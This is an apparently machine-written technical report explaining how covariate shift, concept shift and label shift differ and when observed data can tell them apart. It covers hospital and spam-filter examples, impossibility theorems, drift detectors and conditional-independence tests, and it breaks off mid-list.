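# Identifying whether a distribution shift is covariate or concept shift from observed data

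## What covariate shift, concept shift and identifiability mean

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a predictive model and the data it is later run on. Such a model predicts an outcome y, such as whether a patient will deteriorate, from inputs x, such as age, blood tests and vital signs. The shift is called covariate shift if the mix of inputs (which statisticians call covariates) changes, and concept shift if the outcome that tends to go with a given input changes. Either can cause the same fall in accuracy, but they need different repairs, so it matters which one has happened and whether we can tell from the available data.

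A hypothetical risk model uses a single blood marker to predict which hospital patients will deteriorate. At the first hospital, 20% of patients have a high reading, and 70% of them deteriorate. The other 80% have a low reading, and 10% of them deteriorate. The model flags everyone with a high reading, so it misclassifies the 6% of all patients who have a high reading but stay well and the 8% who have a low reading but deteriorate, for an error rate of 14%. At a second hospital, the same model has an error rate of 24%.

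The second hospital may be a cardiac centre that receives sicker patients, so that 70% of them have a high reading, while the risk at each reading is unchanged. False alarms then affect 21% of patients and missed cases 3%, for a total error rate of 24%. Alternatively, the mix of patients may be the same as before, but staff treat high readings early, and only 20% of those patients deteriorate. False alarms then affect 16% of patients and missed cases 8%, which again totals 24%. In the first case, the model's risk estimates are still correct, and it makes more errors only because more patients have high readings, for whom outcomes are harder to predict. In the second case, four out of five flags are false alarms, and a model that flagged nobody would be wrong only 12% of the time.

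These figures are invented, but both mechanisms appear in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which lists reasons why a model built on records from a Boston hospital could misjudge risk at another site. Model performance also differs between hospitals in practice. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals use, on 227,091 inpatient encounters in four health systems. The area under the curve, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. This range alone does not explain why performance differed. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (2016) points out that such a score depends on how varied the patients are as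 well as on whether the model's coefficients are right, and that a different patient mix does not make a model invalid.

Covariate shift and concept shift call for different repairs. Under covariate shift, developers can retrain on the old data after giving more weight to the kinds of input that are common in the new setting, according to *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. This takes no new labels (recorded outcomes). Retraining may not even be necessary. Amos Storkey argues in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, that a model which already has the right relation between inputs and outcomes should give the same predictions whatever the mix of inputs. Reweighting helps when the model is too simple, like a straight line through curved data, and can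 fit some inputs well only by fitting others worse. For an abrupt concept shift, the textbook offers little alternative to collecting new labels and training again.

### Two ways to split a joint distribution

The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the frequency of every combination of input and outcome. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the marginal distribution of the inputs, how often each one occurs whatever its outcome, and p(y|x) is the conditional distribution, how likely each outcome is given the input. In the other split, p(y) is how common each outcome is, and p(x|y) is how the inputs are distributed among cases that share an outcome. Call the setting of the first data the source, S, and the later or different setting the target, T. The definitions are then:

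- Covariate shift: p_S(x) ≠ p_T(x), while p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x).
- Concept shift: p_S(y|x) ≠ p_T(y|x), whether or not p(x) differs.
- Label shift: p_S(y) ≠ p_T(y), while p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y).

Storkey's example of covariate shift is a public smoking ban, which changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer for a given smoking habit. The usual example of label shift is a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Concept shift covers changes in what a label means, such as new diagnostic criteria for a mental illness, and changes in the world that don't affect that meaning, such as the early treatment at the second hospital.

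Some authors add a causal condition. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the term covariate shift only where the inputs cause the outcome, and label shift only where the outcome causes the inputs. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) questions how useful the condition is, since many real tasks mix the two directions. The definitions above leave out causal direction because it is a reason to expect one shift rather than another, and that reason is easier to debate when it is not already part of the definition.

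These classes are less tidy than the list makes them look. Label shift nearly always changes p(y|x) too, which follows from Bayes' rule:

p_T(y|x) ∝ p_S(y|x) · p_T(y) / p_S(y)

Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of infected people and 10% of uninfected people. If one person in ten is infected, a positive result means a 50% chance of infection. If an epidemic raises the share to three in ten, the same result means a 79% chance. p(y|x) has changed even though the virus and the test have not. Label shift like this is therefore ordinarily a kind of concept shift on the definitions used here. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, remark that one would at first expect p(y|x) to stay the same, because what it means to belong to a class has not changed.

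With two outcomes, the exception is a problem in which the input determines the outcome. González and colleagues describe two classes whose inputs fall in separate numerical ranges. If one class becomes more common, p(x) changes, but each input still belongs to the same class with certainty, so the shift is both a label shift and a covariate shift. To keep their categories separate, they require covariate shift to change p(x|y) as well.

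Both factors of p(x) p(y|x) can also change together. In practice, a second hospital may well receive sicker patients and also treat them earlier. Moreno-Torres and colleagues list this case separately but do not pursue it, calling such shifts "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". The broad definition of concept shift includes the mixed case, so every difference in the joint distribution is either covariate shift or concept shift. But under that definition, we cannot tell from a finding of concept shift whether the inputs changed as well. For a mixed case, it is often more useful to ask how much each change contributed to the loss in performance.

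### Rival uses of the same words

Other papers use "concept shift" and "concept drift" in different senses. In problems where inputs cause outcomes, Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "concept shift" only when p(x) stays the same. *Frouros* (2022), which presents a software library for detecting drift, uses "concept drift" for a change in p(y|x), whether or not p(x) also changes, and this report uses "concept shift" in that sense. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies the term to any change in the joint distribution, because a growing number of publications do so, and *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) keeps that definition. In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn specify in a footnote that they mean only the relation between input and label. Under the widest definition, a "concept drift detector" may raise an alarm when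 only the mix of inputs has changed.

The term "covariate shift" is also used inconsistently. *Characterizing Concept Drift* uses "covariate drift" for any change in p(x), and reserves "pure covariate drift" for cases where p(y|x) does not change. The definitions that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected include one in which covariate shift occurs when p(y|x) changes, the reverse of the common meaning. The hospital paper on sensor fusion shows how the looser usage can mislead. Its example of covariate shift is a site where patients have higher readings of a heart marker, which raises the predicted risk "without a corresponding increase in the true rate of events". If p(y|x) were the same at both sites and the model had it right, the true rate would rise along with the predictions. So either the model was already wrong about such patients in Boston, or the example is concept shift. Perhaps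 for this reason, some recent work uses symbols instead of these names. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), for example, uses "X shift" and "Y|X shift".

### What it takes for data to give an answer

A quantity is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely. The same definition applies to a yes-or-no question such as "did p(y|x) change?". To show that a question is not identifiable, it is enough to describe two possible worlds that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data but have different answers, since no sample, however large, could distinguish them.

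Non-identifiability is a separate problem from having too little data. Suppose the second hospital has recorded outcomes for only two patients with high readings, and both stayed well. The chance of that is 9% if the old risk of 70% still holds and 64% if early treatment has cut the risk to 20%. This only suggests that the risk has fallen, but a few hundred more outcomes would settle the question. If the hospital has instead recorded millions of marker readings but no outcomes, more readings would make the estimate of p_T(x) more precise, but they would not determine p_T(y|x) on their own. That would require a different kind of data or an assumption from outside the data.

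What is identifiable therefore depends on what people have recorded, and three situations come up again and again.

In the first case, only the source has labels. The analyst has inputs with outcomes from the first hospital and inputs alone from the second, and so knows p_S(x, y) and p_T(x). Machine learning researchers often work in this setting because outcomes are slow or expensive to collect. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) notes that the analyst cannot know in advance whether covariate shift, label shift or something in between has occurred, although estimates made under the two assumptions tend to differ conspicuously. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) also treats covariate shift and label shift as impossible to tell apart from the data alone under its assumptions.

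In the blood-marker model, assuming covariate shift or label shift can lead to very different predictions. Suppose a third hospital has high readings in 40% of its patients and no outcomes yet. An analyst who assumes covariate shift keeps the risks of 70% and 10%, and predicts that 34% of patients will deteriorate. An analyst who assumes label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed instead. At the first hospital, 64% of the patients who deteriorated had high readings, compared with 8% of those who stayed well. With those rates, 40% of patients would have high readings only if about 58% were going to deteriorate. Both analysts have used the same records correctly, and the readings are not enough to determine which prediction the hospital should use to plan its intensive-care beds.

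In the second situation, both settings have labels, so the analyst knows p_S(x, y) and p_T(x, y) and can compare p(y|x) directly. The comparison works only in the overlap, the set of inputs that occur with positive probability in both settings. If the second hospital admits children and the first never did, no record from the first shows what p_S(y|x) is for a child. Chen and Xia state formally that a conditional probability is unique only where its inputs occur, so an average that extends beyond those inputs can take arbitrary values. They propose matching source inputs with nearby target inputs and comparing the outcomes in each pair. The result can be estimated from data, but it measures something somewhat different, since a difference in outcomes may reflect the distance between the paired inputs.

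In the third situation, the analyst has data from several labelled environments, which are settings where the same variables were recorded under different conditions, such as ten hospitals or one hospital over ten years. The analyst can then look for invariance, a conditional distribution that is the same in every environment. Comparing two environments shows only whether p(y|x) differed once, while comparing ten can show which relations tend to stay the same when conditions change. Those relations could still differ in an eleventh hospital.

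All of these can be written using a domain indicator, D, which records where each point in the pooled data came from: D = 0 for the source, D = 1 for the target, and further values if there are more environments. Then p_S(y|x) is p(y|x, D = 0) and p_T(y|x) is p(y|x, D = 1). If the two are equal, p(y|x) in the pooled data equals them both, because it is a weighted average of them. So p(y|x, D) = p(y|x) for either value of D, which is the definition of Y being independent of D given X. The converse also holds, so within the overlap "no concept shift" and "Y is independent of D given X" are the same statement. In the hospital example, this means that once the doctor knows a patient's readings, knowing the hospital doesn't improve the forecast. Label shift reverses the roles of X and Y, so X is independent of D given Y. Among patients with the same outcome, the readings then give no information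 about which hospital they came from.

Independence of Y and D given X is evidence against concept shift only where the two settings' inputs overlap. If an input x occurs in only one setting, x determines D, so Y and D are trivially independent given x. A test may therefore find no dependence between Y and D given X because p(y|x) is stable, or only because few patients at one hospital resemble those at the other.

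The same question arises when a developer replaces one AI model with another, where D is now which model produced a response. If the new model behaves differently, it may be getting different situations or responding differently to the same ones. A fix that stopped bad behaviour in the old model is more likely to still work if the situations have changed than if the responses to them have.

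## Why unlabelled data cannot reveal the kind of shift

When only the source has labels, even an analyst with unlimited data knows no more than p_S(x, y) and p_T(x). Now pick any conditional distribution q(y|x), that is, any rule that gives each input a set of outcome probabilities adding up to one, and define a target distribution as

p_T(x, y) = p_T(x) q(y|x)

Summing the target distribution p_T(x)q(y|x) over the outcomes y gives p_T(x), the input distribution the analyst observed, because the probabilities q(y|x) add up to one. This holds for every q. If p(x) has changed, setting q equal to the source's p_S(y|x) gives a covariate shift, and choosing a q that differs from p_S(y|x) on inputs that occur in both the source and the target gives a concept shift. The analyst would observe the same data in either case, so the kind of shift is not identifiable.

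The likelihood of the target inputs x₁, …, xₙ is p_T(x₁) × … × p_T(xₙ). It does not depend on q, which also shows that the inputs cannot favour one q over another. The analyst may have good reasons to favour one, such as knowing that two hospitals follow the same treatment protocol, but those reasons come from outside the target inputs. Tasche (2026) concludes in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that without assumptions about the shift, nobody can meaningfully predict the target's labels, or even how common each label is.

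### One set of records, three answers

Take a spam filter whose only input is whether an email contains a link (X = 1) or not (X = 0). The outcome is whether the email is spam (Y = 1). In the source, half of all emails contain a link, and 80% of those are spam, compared with 20% of emails without a link. In the target, 65% of emails contain a link, but none of the emails are labelled. We want to estimate what share of the target's emails are spam.

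Covariate shift and label shift give different spam rates. Under covariate shift, the rate is 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.59.

Under label shift, 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate email contain a link, as in the source. If the target's spam rate is π, the share of emails with a link is 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.2 + 0.6π. Setting this equal to 0.65 gives π = 0.75.

Alternatively, spammers may have learned to avoid links, reversing the old relation so that 20% of emails with a link are spam and 80% of emails without one are. The spam rate is then 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.41.

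| Assumption | Spam rate with a link | Spam rate without a link | Overall spam rate | Accuracy of a filter that flags links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 80% | 20% | 59% | 80% |
| Label shift | 92% | 43% | 75% | 80% |
| Flipped labels | 20% | 80% | 41% | 20% |

All three rows fit the records perfectly, and with no assumption at all the spam rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Target inputs can rule out some possibilities. Under label shift, the share of emails with a link must lie between 20% and 80%, so a share of 90% would rule out label shift alone. (A later section covers methods that get more out of the label shift assumption.) Covariate shift allows any p_T(x) within the source's range of inputs, so a change in the inputs within that range cannot rule it out.

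If p(x) has not changed, there is no covariate shift by definition, but unlabelled data cannot show whether the concept has changed. Suppose the share of emails with a link stays at 50% while the labels flip. The filter's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%, but the overall spam rate stays at 50%, so even knowing that rate would not reveal the change.

Estimating the filter's accuracy is, in general, no easier than identifying the kind of shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if p_T(y|x) is. Suppose two versions of p_T(y|x) both fit the data. A classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first version makes Y = 1 more likely than the second does, and 1 wherever it makes Y = 1 less likely, has a higher error rate under the first version. Since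 the data do not determine which version is true, they do not determine this classifier's accuracy.

The proof allows a particular classifier to have the same accuracy under both versions, as the link filter does in the first two rows of the table. This can also happen in Garg and colleagues' example with two bell curves. If the two classes are equally common in the source, a cut-off halfway between the curves has the same error under covariate shift and label shift. Garg and colleagues state that the two errors differ for every classifier in this example, but one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. Their general result still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose errors differ. A filter that flags every email is such a classifier, with 59% accuracy under covariate shift and 75% under label shift.

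### The impossibility theorems of 2010

It might seem that an analyst who is willing to assume covariate shift has escaped the problem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that this assumption guarantees much less than its popularity suggests. In their setting, a learning algorithm receives labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target, and outputs a classifier. They compare its target error with that of the best classifier in some fixed class H, such as all cut-offs on a line. The algorithm succeeds if it gets within a chosen margin of that best error, with high probability, from samples whose sizes depend only on the margin and the probability. They consider three assumptions:

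- The inputs are similar. For any two classifiers in H, the inputs on which they disagree are about equally common in source and target.
- One classifier in H has a low error in both settings.
- Covariate shift holds.

Covariate shift combined with either similar inputs or a good joint classifier does not guarantee success. In each case, any given algorithm has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more on some tasks. Similar inputs and a good joint classifier together are enough, even without covariate shift, because a classifier's target error is at most its source error plus one term for the difference in inputs and another for the best joint error. An analyst can estimate the difference in inputs from unlabelled data, but the best joint error depends on target labels, so the analyst has to assume it is low.

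A construction by Ben-David and colleagues shows why assuming covariate shift helps so little. The source inputs lie at the odd-numbered points of a fine grid and the target inputs at the even-numbered points, so any interval contains about the same share of each. Every source label is 0. The target labels could all be 0 or all be 1, and covariate shift holds either way, because no input occurs in both settings and so none can have two different values of p(y|x). Whatever classifier the algorithm outputs, its error rates on the two possible targets add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them. Requiring the inputs to overlap does not fully solve the problem. Ben-David and colleagues point out that each missing point could have a tiny probability instead of none. The target labels then become identifiable in principle, but no single sample size is large enough for all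 such cases.

Another pair of their examples concerns the choice of repair. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. Target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The algorithm chooses a cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. Without reweighting, the best cut-off is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of source inputs but gives every target input a 0. With reweighting, only the source inputs above 0.9 count. These all have label 1, so the cut-off moves up to 1 and every target input gets a 1.

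If covariate shift holds, the target labels are 1, and reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to 0%. If p(y|x) has changed and the target labels are 0, reweighting raises the error rate from 0% to 100%. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from them whether reweighting, the standard repair for covariate shift, will help or hurt.

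### How much data covariate shift still requires

Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, grant the algorithm much more. Covariate shift holds, every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, and the algorithm knows a very simple class of classifiers, one of which makes no errors on the target. Even so, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states the bound exactly. For some such class, no algorithm can succeed if the source and target examples together number fewer than

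√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) |X|)

where |X| is the number of possible inputs, ε the tolerated error rate and δ the tolerated chance of failure. Suppose each patient record consists of 40 yes-or-no facts, which makes about 1.1 trillion possible records. With ε and δ both at 5%, the minimum is about 940,000 examples. With 60 facts per record, it is about 960 million.

This is a shortage of data rather than a failure of identifiability, and it is less severe than it looks from the numbers. In the settings where Ben-David and Urner find almost matching upper bounds, most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are usually easy to collect. The bound also describes a worst case, in which the label of one input gives no information about the labels of similar inputs. If the boundaries between classes mostly run through regions where few inputs fall, giving each target input the label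 of its nearest source neighbour has a finite-sample error guarantee. That guarantee improves slowly with more data, however. With ten input variables, halving the term that depends on sample size takes 2,048 times as many labelled examples.

To avoid relying on worst cases, *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) starts from a probability distribution over the tasks that an algorithm might face. It proves that any algorithm's error has a lower limit set by the uncertainty about target labels that remains after the algorithm has received its data. An analyst may therefore face a low limit because of good background knowledge.

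### What input-only drift detectors detect

Organisations often monitor predictive models with drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when recent data differ from a reference sample. Many work without labels, since labels can be slow to arrive. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that it takes 30 to 180 days to learn whether a card payment was fraudulent, and one to three years to learn whether a consumer loan went bad. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) defines the task as testing whether p(x) is the same in two batches of data. Such a test can detect a change in p(x), whether or not p(y|x) also changes, but it cannot detect a change in p(y|x) alone.

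Some detectors track the model's scores, its confidence, or how often two models disagree, instead of the raw inputs, but they have the same limitation. As long as the models stay fixed, each of these quantities is a function of x, so its distribution in the target depends only on p_T(x). Two fixed models will disagree exactly as often as before if the input distribution has not changed, although Solozobov's survey of monitoring methods lists disagreement between models as a way to detect concept drift.

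Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years by the lender Lending Club. Four label-free monitors compared altered data with the original, using measures such as the population stability index, which rises as two histograms diverge. Many firms treat an index above 0.2 as an alarm. When Solozobov altered the borrowers' features, the index rose by as much as 1.84 for the features and 0.92 for the model's scores. When Solozobov changed only the outcomes, every monitor's reading stayed exactly the same in every time window. The algebra requires this result, so the experiment is better read as a check on the software than as a discovery about loans, which is why Solozobov calls it a "structural verification".

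These detectors also flag harmless changes. Solozobov cites a study by Eck and colleagues of models deployed in supply chains, in which every test for a change in distribution was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in operation. With enough data, a test will detect differences in p(x) that are too small to affect decisions.

The best argument for monitoring only the inputs is that p(x) and p(y|x) often change together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) attributes this assumption to the whole family of input-only detectors. For example, a hospital that opens a cardiac unit will receive different patients and will probably treat them differently too, so an alarm is a good reason to collect some labels. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that p(y|x) is unchanged, because there would also be no alarm if treatment had changed and the patients had not.

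### Why accuracy estimates without labels often work

In many experiments, researchers have estimated a model's accuracy on unlabelled target data, checked the estimate against labels they had held back, and found that it was close. These results may seem to conflict with the claim that accuracy is not identifiable from unlabelled data.

Garg and colleagues present both the impossibility proof and one of the more successful methods for estimating target error in the same paper. Their method, average thresholded confidence, scores the model's confidence in each prediction. Using labelled source data, it sets a cut-off so that the share of source cases scoring below it equals the model's error rate. If the model gets 10% of source cases wrong, for example, the cut-off is the score that 10% of cases fall below. The method then estimates the target error as the share of target cases below the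 same cut-off. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best version of the method was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for averaging the model's confidence.

Their explanation is that every such method relies on some assumption about the shift, stated or not, and works when that assumption is roughly true. If the spam filter reports 80% confidence in each decision, matching its accuracy on the source data, then averaging its confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 80% in every row of the table. This estimate is exactly right under covariate shift and under label shift, but 60 points too high if the labels have flipped.

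Many common benchmarks favour these methods because their design mostly excludes concept shift. Researchers often create the shift by adding blur or noise to photographs, and a blurred photograph of a dog still gets the label "dog". The estimates get worse when the shift is less favourable. On a benchmark of living things, Garg and colleagues' method was off by 4.2 points when the target contained the same subgroups as the source, and by 11.4 points when it contained new ones. On a similar benchmark of objects, the error with new subgroups was 18.3 points.

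Confidence can be an unreliable guide to accuracy even under covariate shift. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple problem with two features, one that determines the label and one that is only correlated with it. Their method estimates accuracy correctly however much the second feature's correlation with the label changes. But it overestimates accuracy if the range of the first feature shrinks, even though p(y|x) is unchanged because the first feature still determines the label.

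*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger comparison. It tested how well ten methods ranked models by accuracy, using 29 shifted datasets and 1,444 trained models. A method counted as effective on a dataset if its rank correlation was above 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on the standard corrupted versions of two small image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On each of three datasets where the target was a subgroup that models tend to get wrong, at most one method was effective. For chest X-rays, the average correlation was negative, so the methods tended to rank the worse models higher.

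The nine methods that worked on corrupted images also worked on NICO++, a set of photographs with widely varying backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest the methods worked there because NICO++ has a large covariate shift and a small concept shift. This explanation would fit the theory, but they did not test it. They explain the subgroup failures differently. Models trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently classify blond men as not blond. These confident errors make the estimates fail, even though the meaning of the label has not changed.

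How far we should rely on label-free accuracy estimates outside image benchmarks depends on how common concept shift is there. In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that concept shift, a change in p(y|x), was the most common kind. Five datasets are too few to give a general rate, but hospital and loan records are also tabular, and a method's good results on blurred photographs are little reason to trust its accuracy estimates for them.

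Later methods still need an assumption. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged p(y|x) as a common assumption in this field, and notes that research so far has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where a change originates. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a second, large model trained on broad data, because estimates based only on the outputs of the model under test become unreliable under shift. The second model's predictions serve as approximate labels, but they are reliable only if the relation between inputs and outcomes in its training data still holds. That relation is unlikely to change for photographs of dogs. But a model trained on older medical records would still predict a 70% risk for patients with a high blood marker, even at a hospital that had begun treating them early.

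## What labelled data from both sides can establish

If analysts have recorded outcomes from the target as well as the source, they can compare p(y|x) directly. Wherever p_T(x) is above zero,

p_T(y|x) = p_T(x, y) / p_T(x)

and the labelled target data determine both terms on the right. The same holds for the source. On the overlap, both conditional distributions are therefore identifiable, and "there is no concept shift here" becomes a hypothesis that data can test. For the spam filter, a few hundred labelled target emails that contain a link would tell covariate shift, label shift and flipped labels apart, since each predicts a different share of spam among them.

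Suppose the second hospital has recorded outcomes for 100 patients. Twenty had high readings, and four of those deteriorated. If the first hospital's risk of 70% still held, a result this low would occur about once in 180,000 samples, so the risk has almost certainly changed. This calculation compares patients with the same reading. A test that compared the two hospitals' joint distributions would also detect a difference at the cardiac centre, where only the mix of patients is different. Zhu and Zhao (2026), in *Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, give this as the reason why standard two-sample tests do not show whether the conditional distribution has changed.

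When the input takes only a few values, a permutation test works well. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the hospital labels among patients who share a reading and recalculates the difference in outcomes between hospitals. If the hospital makes no difference once the reading is known, the real labelling is as likely as any shuffled one, so the analyst can set the false-alarm rate at any sample size. The test needs patients from both hospitals with the same reading, and in practice there may be none.

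### Inputs that occur on only one side

Suppose the first hospital never admits children, but they make up 30% of the second hospital's patients. Because the source distribution contains no children, their source risk, p_S(y|x), can be set to any number from 0 to 1, as Chen and Xia show in their proof. Depending on the number chosen, the average of p_S(y|x) over the second hospital's patients can change by up to 30 percentage points, and so can any measure of concept shift that relies on this average. Chen and Xia argue that this makes earlier bounds on a model's target error loose and impossible to estimate.

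To pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, they use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place. The total cost of the cheapest plan, γ*, serves as the measure of covariate shift, and concept shift is the average difference in outcomes across its pairs:

S_concept = average over pairs (x_S, x_T) from γ* of W₁(p_S(y|x_S), p_T(y|x_T))

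W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the transport cost between two outcome distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is the difference between the two risks. The cost also includes a term, weighted by β, that favours plans in which each input has several partners. When β is above zero, exactly one plan has the lowest cost. The measure is defined even when the inputs on the two sides don't overlap, because the pairs contain only inputs that occur. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) shows that this paired definition agrees with the usual point-by-point one if p(x) is the same on both sides and β is zero.

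When p(x) differs, they can differ even on whether there is any concept shift. Suppose risk rises by one percentage point per year of age at both hospitals, and the second hospital's patients are ten years older on average. The plan has to pair patients whose ages differ by at least ten years on average, so it gives a concept shift of about 10 points even though p(y|x) is identical at both hospitals.

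Chen and Xia use the two measures to bound a model's error in the target:

target error ≤ source error + L_h L′ S_covariate + L S_concept

L_h is the most the model's prediction can change per unit of distance between inputs. L and L′ are the most the loss can change per unit change in the true outcome and in the prediction, respectively. If the loss is the absolute error, both are 1. In the last example, a model that predicts the right risk at every age has an L_h of 0.01 per year. The bound therefore allows an increase of about 20 points in its error, half of it from "concept shift", even though the model doesn't need correcting.

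Estimating the measures from samples raises further problems. With many input variables, two samples from the same distribution can lie far apart, which inflates the estimate of covariate shift. Chen and Xia correct for this by subtracting the distance between two halves of the same sample. For concept shift, they compare the single recorded outcomes in each pair, because the full outcome distributions are unknown. This estimate is accurate if the input determines the outcome, but otherwise it includes random variation as well as shift. In a simulation with a true shift of 1.0, the estimate was too high by 0.14 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, by 0.49 at 1, and by 10.3 at 10.

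This matters a great deal for outcomes like patient deterioration. If we pair patients with the same reading from two identical hospitals that have the original blood-marker figures, outcomes differ in 42% of pairs with high readings and 18% of pairs with low readings. The estimator would therefore give a concept shift of about 0.23 when the true value is zero. For the hospital that treats high readings early, it would give about 0.27 when the true value is 0.10. Chen and Xia prove that the unpredictability of the outcomes sets an upper limit on this excess, but here the limit is too high to be useful.

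Their experiments mainly test the error bound. The first uses data from a competition to predict a transition temperature for mutated enzymes, some from families absent from the training data. They trained a small neural network on 60 families and calculated the bound for each of the other 120. For most families, the bound was slightly above the actual error. The concept-shift term was large, which they suggest is why thousands of contestants struggled. On ColoredMNIST, a set of 70,000 coloured images of handwritten digits, the bound followed the test error closely throughout training. On PACS, a set of 9,991 pictures of objects in several visual styles, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error.

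These results are good evidence that the bound can warn of high error, but weaker evidence about the kind of shift. Nobody knows the true amount of concept shift between enzyme families, and noisy measurements or distance between the paired enzymes could inflate the estimate. To decide whether p(y|x) has changed, it seems safer to compare outcomes where the inputs overlap and leave the question open elsewhere.

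### Why continuous inputs need an assumption

If the marker is continuous, overlap is not enough, because almost every patient has a unique reading. Suppose a patient at the first hospital has a reading of 3.4172 and deteriorates, while a patient at the second has 3.4189 and stays well. To learn anything from comparing them, we have to assume that the risk within each hospital is nearly the same at both readings.

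Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that some such assumption is unavoidable. The hypothesis to test is that Y is independent of D given X, where X is continuous. Suppose a test's false-alarm rate is at most α, such as 5%, for every continuous distribution in which the hypothesis is true. Then, at any sample size, its chance of raising an alarm is also at most α for every continuous distribution in which the hypothesis is false. The test is therefore no better at detecting a false hypothesis than a program that ignores the data and raises an alarm at random with probability α.

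The proof turns a concept shift into a covariate shift by changing the data very slightly. Suppose both hospitals record the marker to nine decimal places, and the second treats high readings early, so 70% of patients with high readings deteriorate at the first hospital and 20% at the second. In another world, the last digit is even for every patient who deteriorates and odd for every patient who stays well, at both hospitals. There, p(y|x) is the same at both hospitals because the last digit determines the outcome. Only the inputs differ, since 70% of the high readings at the first hospital end in an even digit, compared with 20% at the second. Yet moving from one world to the other changes each reading by at most a billionth, so a test that usually reports a concept shift in the first world will usually report one in the second, where there is none. Checking the ninth digit doesn't solve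 the problem in general, because the outcome could be encoded in a later digit, such as the hundredth. Shah and Peters use binary digits and add a little noise to keep the distribution continuous.

Shah and Peters remark that the theorem requires only the conditioning variable, here X, to be continuous, so it still applies to the hospital example, where the domain indicator D and the outcome each take only two values. They also note that when one of the other variables is an indicator, the theorem gives an impossibility result for comparing two conditional distributions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version that requires only that no single value of the conditioning variable has positive probability.

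Shah and Peters treat each record's D as random, but studies often fix in advance how many records come from each side. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) cover this case in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* with a separate proof for two samples of fixed size, although they state their theorem for continuous outcomes.

Rounding the inputs may not help. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that the difficulty of testing depends on how likely the same input is to appear twice. If all 1.1 trillion possible records of 40 yes-or-no facts were equally likely, a million patients would include, on average, less than one matching pair.

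The usual remedy is to assume smoothness, meaning that p(y|x) changes little between neighbouring inputs. Analysts can then group similar readings into bins and shuffle the hospital labels within each bin. In a wide bin, one hospital's patients may have higher readings than the other's, which can cause a false alarm, while a narrow bin may hold too few patients to reveal a real change. The bins have to shrink as the sample grows because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a larger sample makes small differences within a bin detectable, which can make false alarms harder to control.

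Smoothness makes testing possible, but detecting small departures from independence still takes a lot of data. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) covers the case of one continuous input and two discrete variables. Under the paper's smoothness conditions, the smallest departure that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the sample size. Detecting a departure one tenth as large therefore takes about 316 times as much data, compared with 100 times for a difference in a simple average.

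### How Hu and Lei's test works

Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, designed a test for labelled samples from both sides. The test uses ranks from conformal prediction, which show how well a new case fits with earlier ones.

1. Split each side's records into a fitting part and a testing part.
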